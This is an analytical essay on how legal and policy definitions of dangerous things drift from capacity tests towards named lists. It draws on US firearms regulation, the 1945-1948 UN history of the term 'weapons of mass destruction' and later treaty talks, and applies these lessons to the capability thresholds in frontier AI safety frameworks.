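# Defining Dangerous AI by What It Could Be Adapted to Do: Lessons from the Term "Weapons of Mass Destruction"

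## Four ways to define a dangerous thing

Diplomats today use "weapons of mass destruction" to mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The phrase started out wider. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". By August 1948 a United Nations commission had turned that description into a list of weapon types, with a clause for future weapons of comparable effect. Companies that build the most capable AI models, and legislators who regulate those companies, now face a similar drafting problem. They have to define which models are dangerous enough to need special safeguards before anyone has seen the next model. Whether their definitions are also narrowing into lists depends partly on what kind of definition they first wrote.

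### One drone, four answers

A capacity test classifies a thing by what it could do, or what someone could make it do, regardless of what it consists of or what its maker calls it. A named list names each item it covers. Some lists name technologies or designs, such as guided missiles, and others name individual systems by make and model. It helps to distinguish the two because they become outdated at very different speeds. A proxy is an easily measured property that stands in for the one that matters, as when a law uses an engine's size to represent how much it pollutes.

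An invented example shows how much these definitions can differ. Suppose a firm sells a crop-spraying drone called the Heron 1. It weighs 110 kilograms at take-off, and a farm mechanic could replace its tank with another load in an afternoon. A year later the firm releases the Heron 2, which can lift the same load but has a lighter frame and weighs 90 kilograms at take-off. A university flies a 130-kilogram weather glider, whose sealed hull is full of instruments and has no room for cargo. A legislature wants to control unmanned aircraft that could carry a weapon into a crowd, and it has four drafts to choose from.

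| Draft definition | Heron 1 | Heron 2 | Weather glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity test: any unmanned aircraft that could carry a weapon into a crowd, or that someone could adapt to do so | In | In | Out |
| Named technologies: armed drones and guided missiles | Out | Out | Out |
| Proxy: any unmanned aircraft above 100 kg at take-off | In | Out | In |
| Named systems: the Heron 1 | In | Out | Out |

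Each of the four definitions sorts the three aircraft differently. The capacity test sorts them all as the legislature would want, but somebody has to examine each aircraft, and the manufacturer may dispute the finding. The list of technologies misses both Herons because they weren't armed at the factory. The weight limit covers a harmless glider but misses the Heron 2, which is as dangerous as the Heron 1, and this can happen even if the firm wasn't trying to avoid the limit. A definition that names the Heron 1 is easy to apply but goes out of date when the next model is launched.

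Drafters often fill gaps in a list with an open clause, which here might read "and any other aircraft of comparable effect". The list would then cover both Herons again, provided someone with the authority to apply the clause does so.

Real definitions mix these kinds. One section of the American firearms regulations, *§ 478.11 Meaning of terms* from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), contains all of them. It defines "armor piercing ammunition" by the metals in a handgun bullet, such as steel, brass or depleted uranium, or by the bullet's calibre and the weight of its jacket, rather than by whether the bullet can pierce armour. The definition of "semiautomatic assault weapon", a term left over from a federal ban that lapsed in 2004, starts with a list of named guns, including the Colt AR-15 and the Steyr AUG, and their copies. It then turns to design and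 includes any semiautomatic rifle that accepts a detachable magazine and has at least two of five features, such as a bayonet mount. "Destructive device" covers bombs, grenades, mines and any similar device, which is an open clause. It also covers large-bore weapons "by whatever name known" that will fire a projectile or that someone could readily convert to fire one, which is a capacity test.

### What "adaptable" adds to "capable"

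A Heron is sold to spray fertiliser, and it falls under the capacity test only because that draft also counts what someone could adapt it to do. "Capable" describes a thing in its present state, while "adaptable" covers what it could become after modification. Without a limit on the modification, "adaptable" covers nearly everything. A determined workshop could gut the weather glider and build a cargo bay, and a good machinist can make a gun from a block of steel. A definition that relies on adaptability therefore has to specify how much modification counts, by whom, and at what cost.

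The U.S. Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a weapon as a firearm if it will expel a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned kits of parts that buyers assemble into guns at home. Some sellers argued that the kits were not firearms, and so sold them without licences, background checks or serial numbers. In an ATF test, a person who had never encountered one such kit built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

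An appeals court had read the Act as covering no kits, however complete. Seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. They compared the 21-minute kit to a starter gun, which Congress expressly included in the Act even though it takes some work to convert it to fire a bullet. Completing the kit took no more time, expertise or specialised equipment than that conversion. But because the plaintiffs had challenged ATF's authority over every kit, the Court only had to find that some kits qualify. It accepted that others might be too incomplete or too cumbersome to count, and did not say where the line falls.

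ATF gives its own answer in the definition of "readily". The process has to be fairly quick and easy, though it need not be the quickest or easiest available, and officials weigh eight factors:

- the time it takes
- how difficult it is
- the expertise it needs
- the equipment it needs
- whether it needs further parts, and how easily people can get them
- the expense
- how much of the object has to change
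- whether the process would damage or destroy the object

The list has no weights or numerical cut-offs. However, the main structural parts of a gun must reach a minimum stage of manufacture to count as an unfinished frame or receiver. A raw casting or unmachined body does not count, even though someone could eventually make a frame or receiver from it.

The coverage of a test like this can also change while its wording stays the same. As the Court recounted, the equipment and materials for making a gun at home cost too much for most people in 1968, but 3D printing and reinforced polymers have since changed that. Law-enforcement agencies submitted about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. A definition based on how hard a product is to convert can adapt to such changes, but an unchanged product can also become regulated because someone else invented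 a better tool.

### Rules and standards

"Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules typically take more effort to write, since the drafters have to work out the answers in advance. Standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for the officials who judge them later.

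Suppose a rule takes *R* hours to write and *r* hours each time someone applies it, while a standard takes *S* hours to write and *s* hours each time, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. The rule takes less time overall once the number of applications exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). If the rule takes 1,000 more hours to write but saves ten hours per application, it breaks even after 100 applications. Speed limits are applied so often that they reach that point almost immediately. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a detailed rule for them would be applied far less often, and the technology may change before the rule breaks even.

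The sum leaves out error and obedience. A rule can cover too much or too little, as the weight limit did with the glider and the Heron 2. But rules have the advantage on obedience, since Kaplow argued that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A drone maker can check a weight limit by weighing the drone, but would need a lawyer to predict whether an official will think it "could carry a weapon into a crowd", and the lawyer may be wrong.

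Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is. A capacity test can therefore be a rule rather than a standard, if the legislature specifies the trial in advance. For example, an aircraft could count if a mechanic with a stated set of tools can fit a 20-kilogram dummy load within four hours. Capacity would still be the criterion, and everyone would know beforehand how it would be tested. The legislature would have to pay for designing the trial, and it should expect some manufacturers to avoid the definition by building drones that take five hours to adapt.

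For AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended starting near the standards end, with high-level principles under close oversight, and probably becoming more rule-based over time, because the risks were poorly understood, many safety practices were still immature, and regulators lacked expertise and information. They accepted that someone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. If they are right, a move from general wording towards specific items can be deliberate and sensible. "Drift" is better reserved for a change in what a definition covers in practice, from a capacity test to a list or proxy or the reverse, without a decision to change its purpose.

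### Frontier AI and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Schuett and colleagues defined it as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, as others improve. Many developers of such models publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that at least 12 companies had one, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine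 of the twelve policies published by then had capability thresholds. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

Three more terms recur in these documents. Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with a model than without it. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. It corresponds to the 21-minute assembly of the gun kit. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

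A capability threshold has the form of a capacity test. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave the example of a system able to provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The brief also described capability as an indirect proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on how people use a system after its release. That is fair, but what counts as a proxy depends on the target. Where a law or framework aims at dangerous capability, training compute is the proxy. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts in late 2024, found wide agreement that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, though the experts were split on what role it should play.

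The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but found that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. In Kaplow's terms, a threshold without a number or a fixed trial is still a standard. Under a voluntary framework, the company that the standard is supposed to restrain also decides what the standard requires.

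### Four signs of drift

Nobody announces drift, but an outsider with access to the texts and the decisions can look for four things:

1. The general wording disappears from later texts, or officials stop citing it when they decide cases.
2. The open clause stays in force and nobody ever applies it.
3. A proxy decides cases alone, and nobody goes on to examine the property it stands for.
4. Listed items stay listed, and unlisted ones stay out, whatever anyone measures about their effects.

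Each of these can have an innocent explanation. An open clause may go unused because nothing comparable has appeared, so better evidence would be a plausible candidate that officials rejected or never considered. A proxy can be useful as a filter. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using training compute this way, to pick out models that may deserve a closer look. The proxy becomes a problem when nobody takes that closer look. Evidence about the list is the hardest to get, because someone must have measured the effects of both listed and unlisted things. If the legislature had named the Heron 1, the evidence would be a Heron 2 that lifts the same load in trials but stays off the list year after year.

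A definition can also drift wider, as nearly happened with the gun kits. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that expressly extended the terms "firearm" and "frame or receiver" to kits and partially complete parts, under a statute whose purpose had not changed since 1968. Two lower courts thought the agency had gone beyond the Act, but seven justices thought the Act had always covered some of these items. A clearer case of widening would show the opposite signs. Officials would cite the general wording to cover things that no list mentions, and would apply the open clause to items whose measured effects are far from comparable.

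## How "adaptable to mass destruction" became a list of weapons, 1945 to 1949

On 15 November 1945, three months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman read a statement to reporters with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, beside him. The three leaders wanted the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945), the commission would make proposals on exchanging basic science, on keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, and on inspection and other safeguards against cheating. It would also propose how to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction".

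The phrase names one weapon and describes the others by what they could be adapted to do. This capacity test is loose, because the leaders set no limit on how much adaptation counts, gave no figure for "mass", and did not explain what makes a weapon "major". Earlier in the statement, they had written that they could not ignore the possibility of "other weapons, or of new methods of warfare" that might threaten civilisation as much as atomic weapons. Wording based on capacity suits that worry because a list cannot include weapons that have not been invented.

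Martin (2012), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, credits the statement with the first use of the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The statement doesn't contain that phrase, and the difference turned out to matter because "weapons of mass destruction" reads like the name of a class. People naturally ask which weapons belong to it, whereas with "adaptable to mass destruction" they have to ask of each weapon whether it could be adapted that way.

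On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, 1(I), which created the Atomic Energy Commission. The resolution gave the commission the same four tasks in almost the same words, including "adaptable to mass destruction". W. Seth Carus's history of the term, *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), at one point gives the 1946 phrase as "capable of". That would leave out weapons that need modification first, which "adaptable to" covers.

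The Assembly returned to the subject at the end of the year. According to a New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand, the British delegation set four conditions for any resolution on disarmament. One was that a ban on atomic bombs should take effect at the same time as bans on other weapons adaptable to mass destruction, which the British thought would be easier to work out. Otherwise governments might agree to give up the bomb and then fail to agree about "another possibly more dangerous weapon" that some state already had. Another condition was that no country should have a veto over the control of such weapons, existing or future.

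A sub-committee of twenty countries, including Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, then agreed a text unanimously, and the Assembly adopted it on 14 December 1946 as Resolution 41(I). As Martin quotes it, the resolution now covered all other major weapons "adaptable now or in the future to mass destruction". The British may well have supplied the words "now or in the future", since they resemble the British condition and Britain sat on the sub-committee. The words also made it explicit that the weapons covered could change over time. A weapon that nobody could adapt in 1946 might be covered in 1960, much as an American statute came to cover more gun kits as tools got cheaper, though its wording stayed the same.

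At this stage, both sides of the emerging Cold War used the broad language. On 14 February 1947, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, spoke of punishing anyone who violated a future convention on "atomic and all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Another delegate read his words back in a United Nations debate.

### Two commissions and one border

Resolution 41(I) also called for a general reduction of armaments and armed forces. To work on that, the Security Council created a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, with a seat for every Council member. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 13 February 1947* (1947) passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. It barred the new commission from "those matters which fall within the competence of the Atomic Energy Commission", as the two Assembly resolutions had defined it.

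The Assembly had made the atomic commission responsible for every major weapon adaptable to mass destruction, so the conventional commission couldn't tell which weapons were left to it until somebody decided what that phrase covered. It made its own jurisdiction the first item in its plan of work, ahead of principles for reducing arms. The Council had asked for proposals within three months, but it took almost five to approve the plan of work, on 8 July 1947. The commission took another thirteen months to settle its jurisdiction.

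Chemical and biological weapons were hard to classify because they were neither atomic nor obviously conventional. The index to the US State Department's published records for 1947 lists "responsibility for control of" as a topic for both bacteriological and lethal chemical weapons, with references scattered across several hundred pages. American officials evidently had to keep returning to the question of who should control them.

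The answer mattered because the atomic commission aimed to eliminate weapons, while the conventional commission aimed to regulate and reduce them. In September 1947 the US State Department drafted a position paper, *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons*, in case Soviet delegates tried to merge the two subjects at the coming Assembly. It argued that the two goals needed separate approaches, both technically and politically. For atomic energy the United States wanted an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the raw materials. Conventional arms might need only inspectors. The commission a weapon fell under therefore determined whether states would have to give it up entirely or could keep some of it.

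The paper gave five more reasons for keeping the subjects apart: atomic energy was unique, more urgent, more important and more complex, and the public needed to see the issues clearly. Most of these concern nuclear fission and have little to do with nerve gas or anthrax. The officials quoted the phrase about other major weapons when they needed the atomic commission's mandate, but offered no plan for those weapons.

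They also gave a tactical reason for keeping the subjects separate. They suspected that the Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, without adequate inspection. Separate talks could preserve what they called "a clear record of Soviet negativism". They would have accepted a merger if they had believed it would produce effective control of both kinds of weapon, but they saw no sign that it would.

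Soviet and allied delegates saw the separation of conventional armaments from weapons of mass destruction as a ploy. In 1948 a delegate defending Soviet policy told an Assembly committee that disarmament that left out atomic weapons was unthinkable. According to the United Nations record, the delegate blamed this "artificial distinction" for wrecking Resolution 41(I). The Americans cited the same resolution to defend the separation, because the Assembly had added that nothing in it should alter the atomic commission's original mandate. Both sides could find support in the text, which had passed unanimously partly because it called for both kinds of disarmament.

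### Why a capacity test made a poor border

The B-29 bomber shows the difficulty. The plane that bombed Hiroshima was a B-29 modified to carry an atomic bomb, and ordinary B-29s had already burned large parts of Tokyo with incendiaries. On a plain reading, the B-29 was a major weapon adaptable to mass destruction. The atomic commission would then have had to propose eliminating heavy bombers, and the conventional commission, whose job was to reduce armaments, could not have discussed one of the most important armaments of the day.

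The wording makes no exception for aircraft on the grounds that they only deliver the bombs that do the destroying. Such an exception would be reasonable, but it would leave open whether incendiary bombs counted. A single B-29 loaded with incendiaries could not burn down a city, but several hundred could. The commissions would have had to decide whether to judge one weapon or as many as an air force might use together, and even rifles can kill on a mass scale in large enough numbers.

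The two committees had to agree on which one of them would handle each weapon. A weapon's destructive capacity is a matter of degree and changes with technology, so a new fuse or a better aircraft could have moved a weapon from one committee to the other. The evidence was also secret, so governments would have had to share test results with their rivals to settle how much harm a biological weapon could do, before they had agreed on any system of inspection.

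A domestic legislature can tolerate some vagueness because a court or an agency will eventually decide the hard cases, as American courts do for gun kits. The obvious body to settle disputes between the two commissions was the Security Council, which had set the boundary between their jurisdictions, but any of its five permanent members could veto a substantive ruling. A disagreement among delegates about how to classify a bomber could therefore continue indefinitely.

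With a list of weapon types, delegates could avoid most of this. They could send atomic bombs to the atomic commission and bombers to the conventional one without measuring anything. In Kaplow's terms, a list is a rule. People can still argue about borderline cases, such as which chemicals count as lethal, but those arguments are much narrower than one about what every weapon could be made to do.

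A list of types was convenient for the commission because it had to divide up work, but that doesn't mean it better describes what makes a weapon dangerous. A body deciding which weapons humanity most needed to abolish might reasonably have accepted more argument to get a definition based more closely on the harm weapons could do.

### Plague, flood, famine or earthquake

Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, did suggest a definition of that kind. *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, a short news item in TIME, reported that the conventional commission had spent part of the previous week discussing what a weapon of mass destruction was. Lindsay proposed including any "instrument or invention" that could do as much harm to "life and property" as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake.

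The item is undated but most likely comes from the second half of 1947. Jurisdiction became the first item of the commission's approved plan in July 1947, and the commission settled the matter in August 1948. Martin places its work on the definition in 1947. The US State Department index cites a single footnote for the commission's field of competence, lethal chemical weapons and bacteriological weapons, and that footnote comes some twenty pages after the September 1947 position paper. This suggests that officials were probably already sorting weapons by type that autumn, around the time Lindsay was proposing to sort them by scale.

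Lindsay's version is a purer capacity test than the 1945 phrase because it doesn't even name the atomic bomb. It also has a benchmark, which the leaders' statement lacked. Delegates could not picture "mass destruction" precisely, but they knew what earthquakes and famines did, and that comparison would also have worked for weapons nobody had invented yet.

Lindsay's wording was still very imprecise. It treated the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which killed about 3,000 people, and the Black Death, which killed tens of millions, as the same standard. The phrase "life and property" was also a problem, because plagues and famines kill people but leave buildings standing. A strict reader could therefore exclude a biological weapon that did exactly what a plague does. Lindsay also wrote "capable" where the three leaders had written "adaptable", so a weapon that needed conversion first might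 not have been covered.

Drafters could have fixed these faults by choosing a number of deaths, stating whether to count one weapon or a whole attack, and adding a sentence on conversion. But the jurisdictional problem would have remained. A fleet of ordinary bombers could do as much damage as a severe earthquake, so Lindsay's test, like the 1945 wording, might have removed bombers from the conventional commission's jurisdiction. The State Department wanted a clean separation between atomic energy and everything else. Lindsay's definition, though appealing as an account of the harm, would have given Soviet delegates a good argument for discussing the two together.

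### The definition of 12 August 1948

The commission adopted a definition on 12 August 1948, with the Soviet Union voting against. It claimed jurisdiction over all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It counted four types as weapons of mass destruction: atomic explosives, "radioactive material weapons", and "lethal chemical and biological weapons". It also included any weapon "developed in the future" whose characteristics gave it a destructive effect comparable to that of the atomic bomb or another weapon on the list.

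In 1948 the commission defined the scope of its work by naming the weapons it would not cover. A year later, American officials described its finding as a definition of "conventional armaments". Later diplomats came to know the exclusion as the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction.

"Radioactive material weapons" are devices that spread radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion. No army had used one in war, so the list went a little beyond weapons with a record of mass killing. The open clause covered inventions still further off. Truman, Attlee and King had raised the possibility of new types in 1945, and the Assembly had written it into Resolution 41(I) in 1946, although the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) credits the commission with foreseeing it "as early as 1948". The commission took the idea out of the general description,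 where earlier drafters had put it, and confined it to a separate clause.

A few cases show what changed. The entries below apply the wording as it stands, since neither commission ever ruled on any of them.

| Weapon | 1945: major weapons adaptable to mass destruction | Lindsay: destruction on the scale of a natural disaster | 1948 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | In | In | In, by name |
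| Existing bombers with incendiaries | Arguably in | In, if a whole fleet counts | Out |
| A single shell of lethal gas | Doubtful | Out | In, by type |
| A disease that destroys crops | In, if it could cause famine | In, if it could cause famine | Unclear |
| A later invention as destructive as an atomic bomb | In | In | In, through the open clause |

The most important change was the exclusion of bombers. The open clause applied a test of destructive effect only to weapons "developed in the future", so a conventional weapon that already existed in August 1948 stayed outside the definition, however destructive it was later found to be. The commission had good reason to draft the clause this way, because otherwise it would have lost its own subject matter again.

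The 1945 leaders had referred to "major" weapons, and a single gas shell could hardly cause mass destruction. The 1948 definition still included such a shell because it covered chemical weapons of any size. This is a sensible way to write a prohibition, since a state allowed to keep small chemical weapons could keep a great many of them. But it meant that the label no longer depended on how much destruction a particular weapon could cause.

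It is unclear whether the list covers the crop disease, because "lethal" could apply to both "chemical" and "biological" or only to "chemical". If it applies to both, a germ that kills wheat but not people might fall outside the list. If it applies only to "chemical", the list includes the germ. Under Lindsay's definition, the delegates would have asked whether the resulting famine was large enough, which is a more relevant question.

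The definition also dropped the word "adaptable". It covered the listed weapons by type and future weapons by their characteristics, with no mention of what someone could convert them to do. It is hard to say whether the delegates noticed the change. The shorter phrase "weapons of mass destruction" had been gradually coming into use for some time. The National Library of New Zealand report uses both it and "weapons adaptable to mass destruction" when summarising the British conditions of 1946, as if they meant the same thing. The State Department's 1947 paper also quotes the long phrase in one place and uses the short one in another.

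### A definition without the Council's approval

Dividing the subject between two commissions led to little work by either. When an Assembly committee met in Paris on 4 October 1948, the Swedish delegate, Rickard Sandler, said that the atomic commission was also supposed to study other weapons of mass destruction, but the conventional commission had defined them. The United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948) also records his view that atomic and biological weapons raised very different questions, so one body should probably not examine both. The atomic commission had not even prepared a draft convention on atomic energy, and its members had decided to adjourn their work.

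Nobody was actively working on chemical and biological weapons. The conventional commission had excluded them because they belonged to the atomic commission, which had spent its time on uranium, inspection and international ownership. Sandler's remark is also evidence against the idea that the list reflected a natural family of weapons, since he accepted that they had little in common as problems of control. They were grouped together because they all fell outside the conventional commission's jurisdiction.

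The Security Council took up the conventional commission's findings a year later. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. On 11 October 1949 the Soviet Union vetoed approval of the commission's definition and its general principles for reducing arms. The US State Department's *Regulation of Conventional Armaments*, a briefing for American delegates, explains that the Council then passed the report to the General Assembly for information only. The majority considered two items of the plan of work complete. The next items were practical safeguards and then proposals for reducing arms.

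The Soviet Union seems to have objected more to dividing the work between two commissions than to the contents of the list. In 1948 it complained about having any division at all, which it called an "artificial distinction", and Gromyko had earlier spoken of a single convention covering atomic weapons and the others together. This may help explain why the definition was generally accepted later, despite failing in the Security Council. Once the commissions were gone, governments that had disagreed about them could still use the list.

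### Did the first wording really mean something different?

This account depends on reading the 1945 phrase as covering any weapon that could be adapted to mass destruction. Carus doubts that the leaders meant it so broadly. He infers that they had particular types of weapon in mind from the start. If he is right, the 1948 definition clarified the phrase, and there is little change in meaning to explain.

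The main evidence for that reading comes from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research. Bush later claimed to have written the phrase and, according to Martin, explained that he meant it to cover biological as well as nuclear weapons. A drafter's later claim about his own wording is weak evidence on its own, but this one has some support. The US State Department index for 1947 lists two of the same pages under Bush and under responsibility for bacteriological weapons, so he may still have been involved with the question then. The British conditions of 1946 also fit, because delegates who thought that bans on the other weapons would be easier to work out presumably had some actual weapons in mind.

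It is also hard to believe that the leaders of Britain and the United States, which had just won a war with enormous fleets of bombers, meant to propose scrapping heavy bombers in half a sentence. If a literal reading implies that, perhaps nobody intended the phrase literally. The word "other" supports this argument because it links the general description to atomic weapons and suggests weapons of a similar kind.

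But the drafters could easily have named chemical and biological weapons if those were all they wanted to cover. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had done so when it banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war. The leaders in 1945 chose a description instead, in a statement that also warned of weapons and methods still unknown. A year later the General Assembly added "now or in the future", which would have been an odd way to refer to a fixed set of weapons.

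The phrase also had the broader meaning in ordinary English. In 1937 Cosmo Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, spoke of "the new weapons of mass destruction". The word history *weapon of mass destruction / WMD /conventional weapon* places his remark in the context of fascist air raids on cities in Spain and China, and takes him to mean conventional weapons used indiscriminately against civilians. A reader in 1945 would therefore not automatically have thought of gas and germs. Lang's usage doesn't settle what Bush meant, though, because Lang was not drafting a treaty.

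Lindsay's proposal is stronger evidence because it came from inside the American delegation during the argument over the definition. If everyone had understood since 1945 that the phrase meant three or four types of weapon, an American adviser would have had little reason to propose a test based on floods and earthquakes. He might have been trying out an idea or supplying a line for the press. Even so, the proposal shows that an adviser to a government that had helped write the original phrase could still define it by the scale of destruction.

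Bush's account is compatible with the plain wording, because a drafter can write a test that covers more than the examples he has in mind. A legislature might pass the capacity test for drones because of an accident with a Heron 1, and the law would also cover the Heron 2, even though the members had all been thinking of the Heron 1. Similarly, Bush could have been thinking of biological weapons when he wrote a phrase that covered more, and his government might have regretted that breadth if anyone had tried to apply the phrase to bombers.

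On that reading, the wording changed more than what governments expected to ban. Atomic and biological weapons were probably included from the start, and chemical weapons were at least strong candidates. Under the 1948 definition, nobody could argue that an existing conventional weapon also belonged by pointing to what it had done to a city, so the commission never had to refute that argument.

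## The clause for future weapons and why nothing has been added under it

The 1948 list could only keep up with new technology through its open clause, which covered any weapon "developed in the future" that was comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed. According to Carus's history of the term, the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for arms control talks in Geneva, had still not identified any new type of such weapon by 2012.

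### What a state would have had to prove

A government that wanted to add a weapon under the clause would first have had to show that it was developed after 12 August 1948. That can be hard because weapons take years to develop. Boeing, for example, began work on the B-52 bomber in 1946 and first flew it in 1952. The commission did not explain whether "developed" refers to the first design, the first working model or entry into service, or whether a much better version of an old weapon counts as a new one.

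The word "characteristics" would have helped the government because it suggests that a weapon can qualify by what it could do, so trials or calculations might be enough evidence before anyone used it. But the government would also have needed a way to measure "destructive effect", and the commission gave no unit. Biological weapons are on the list although they leave buildings standing, so deaths must count as destruction. It is unclear whether lasting illness or ruined farmland also counts.

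Which listed weapon is used for comparison matters even more. Because of the word "or", a new weapon need only match one of them, and they differ greatly. The Hiroshima bomb killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Iraq's 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, one of the deadliest chemical attacks on civilians, killed perhaps 5,000. A single gas shell might kill a handful, and if that were the standard, the clause would cover most modern artillery. The wording doesn't require a comparison with a large gas attack, though a sensible reader would make one.

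The commission named no body to receive evidence or decide these questions, and the Security Council dissolved the commission in 1952. Later treaties used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" without defining it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans such weapons from orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans them from the ocean floor, but each government has to decide for itself which weapons the bans cover.

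American officials continued to say that the term could cover future weapons. Carus recounts that when senators considering the Outer Space Treaty asked what the term covered, Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, and Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, both included weapons beyond the familiar types if they could cause destruction like that of a nuclear weapon. James Leonard, an arms control official, also left room for future weapons when he testified on the Seabed Treaty. Goldberg and Vance's test was stricter than the 1948 wording, which also allows a comparison with chemical or biological weapons. But the senators were asking what the treaty meant, and nobody had a particular new weapon to test against the answer.

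### The Soviet proposal for a general ban

Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, reopened the subject in September 1975. In the Soviet Union's *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975), he warned the General Assembly that states could now develop weapons "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons". He attached a draft treaty banning all new types of weapons of mass destruction. In place of a definition, the draft had a bracketed note that the types were "to be specified through negotiations on the subject".

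The Assembly passed the problem to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a thirty-country body that preceded today's Conference on Disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976), only the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany sent experts to the first informal meetings in April 1976. Experts from eleven countries, including the United States and Britain, attended the second round in August.

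A year later the Soviet Union produced a proper definition. The revised draft, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1977), covered future weapons with effects similar to or more powerful than those of known weapons of mass destruction. They could rely on principles that scientists had yet to discover, or on known principles that nobody had yet applied to such weapons. The draft referred to "destructive and/or injuring effect", which removed the doubt about weapons that kill people but spare buildings. An annex gave an "approximate list" of four types:

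- devices that spread radioactive material without an explosion
- beams of charged or neutral particles
- infrasound, meaning sound too low for people to hear
- electromagnetic radiation

Soviet delegates argued that it is easier to ban a weapon before armies own it. Western governments wanted to wait until someone could clearly identify a new weapon, and the East Germans asked whether that meant waiting until it was in the arsenals. Poland's delegate recalled that some scientists had dismissed the destructive potential of nuclear energy as "sheer fantasy". Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, did call talk of power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, and twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. Governments that had waited for a convincing prototype would have had very little time to negotiate.

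Soviet delegates wanted states to agree to a general ban in principle first, then negotiate further agreements on particular weapons when necessary. Under the general ban, a state that developed a terrible new weapon would at least have broken a promise, even if no treaty named that weapon.

### The case for one weapon at a time

Western governments mostly shared the aim. Britain supported the proposal in principle in 1976 but called the problem "apparently limitless". According to the United Nations' *Special Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1978), by 1977 the British delegation thought a single treaty would achieve little because its scope would be too general and its definitions too vague. It preferred a firm condemnation of such weapons and regular reviews of the subject.

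The Canadians pointed out that each type of weapon has its own problems, including how to verify that states comply. An inspector looking for nerve gas can check for certain chemicals and the equipment that makes them, but it is hard to know what to look for in a laboratory that may be working on an undiscovered principle. The United States feared that a general treaty would needlessly obstruct scientific research and cause continual haggling over which new weapons it covered. Worse, the treaty might create the illusion that governments had dealt with the danger.

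Existing treaties were another difficulty. The Soviet Union mentioned genetic engineering as a possible source of new weapons, but the United States replied that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered weapons made that way. A second treaty on the same weapons could have weakened the first, since a state might then argue that the first had never applied to them. The Soviet Union accepted that its draft should leave out biological weapons that other treaties banned.

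Sweden's position is perhaps the most persuasive on the Western side because the Swedes had welcomed the Soviet initiative but still concluded that an "omnibus agreement" was not possible. Instead, they wanted the committee to review the relevant areas of science for danger signs and quickly negotiate a treaty on any weapon that turned up.

The Soviet draft supports much of the Western criticism. Its general definition seems to cover every future weapon with a large enough effect, but another paragraph required the parties to negotiate an extension if new areas "not covered by this Agreement" emerged. That paragraph would have been unnecessary if the definition covered everything. States would probably have treated the annex as the full list of banned weapons and argued over what to add to it. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where both superpowers had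 vetoes, so the draft created no independent body to decide whether a new weapon counted. The commission had left the same gap in 1948.

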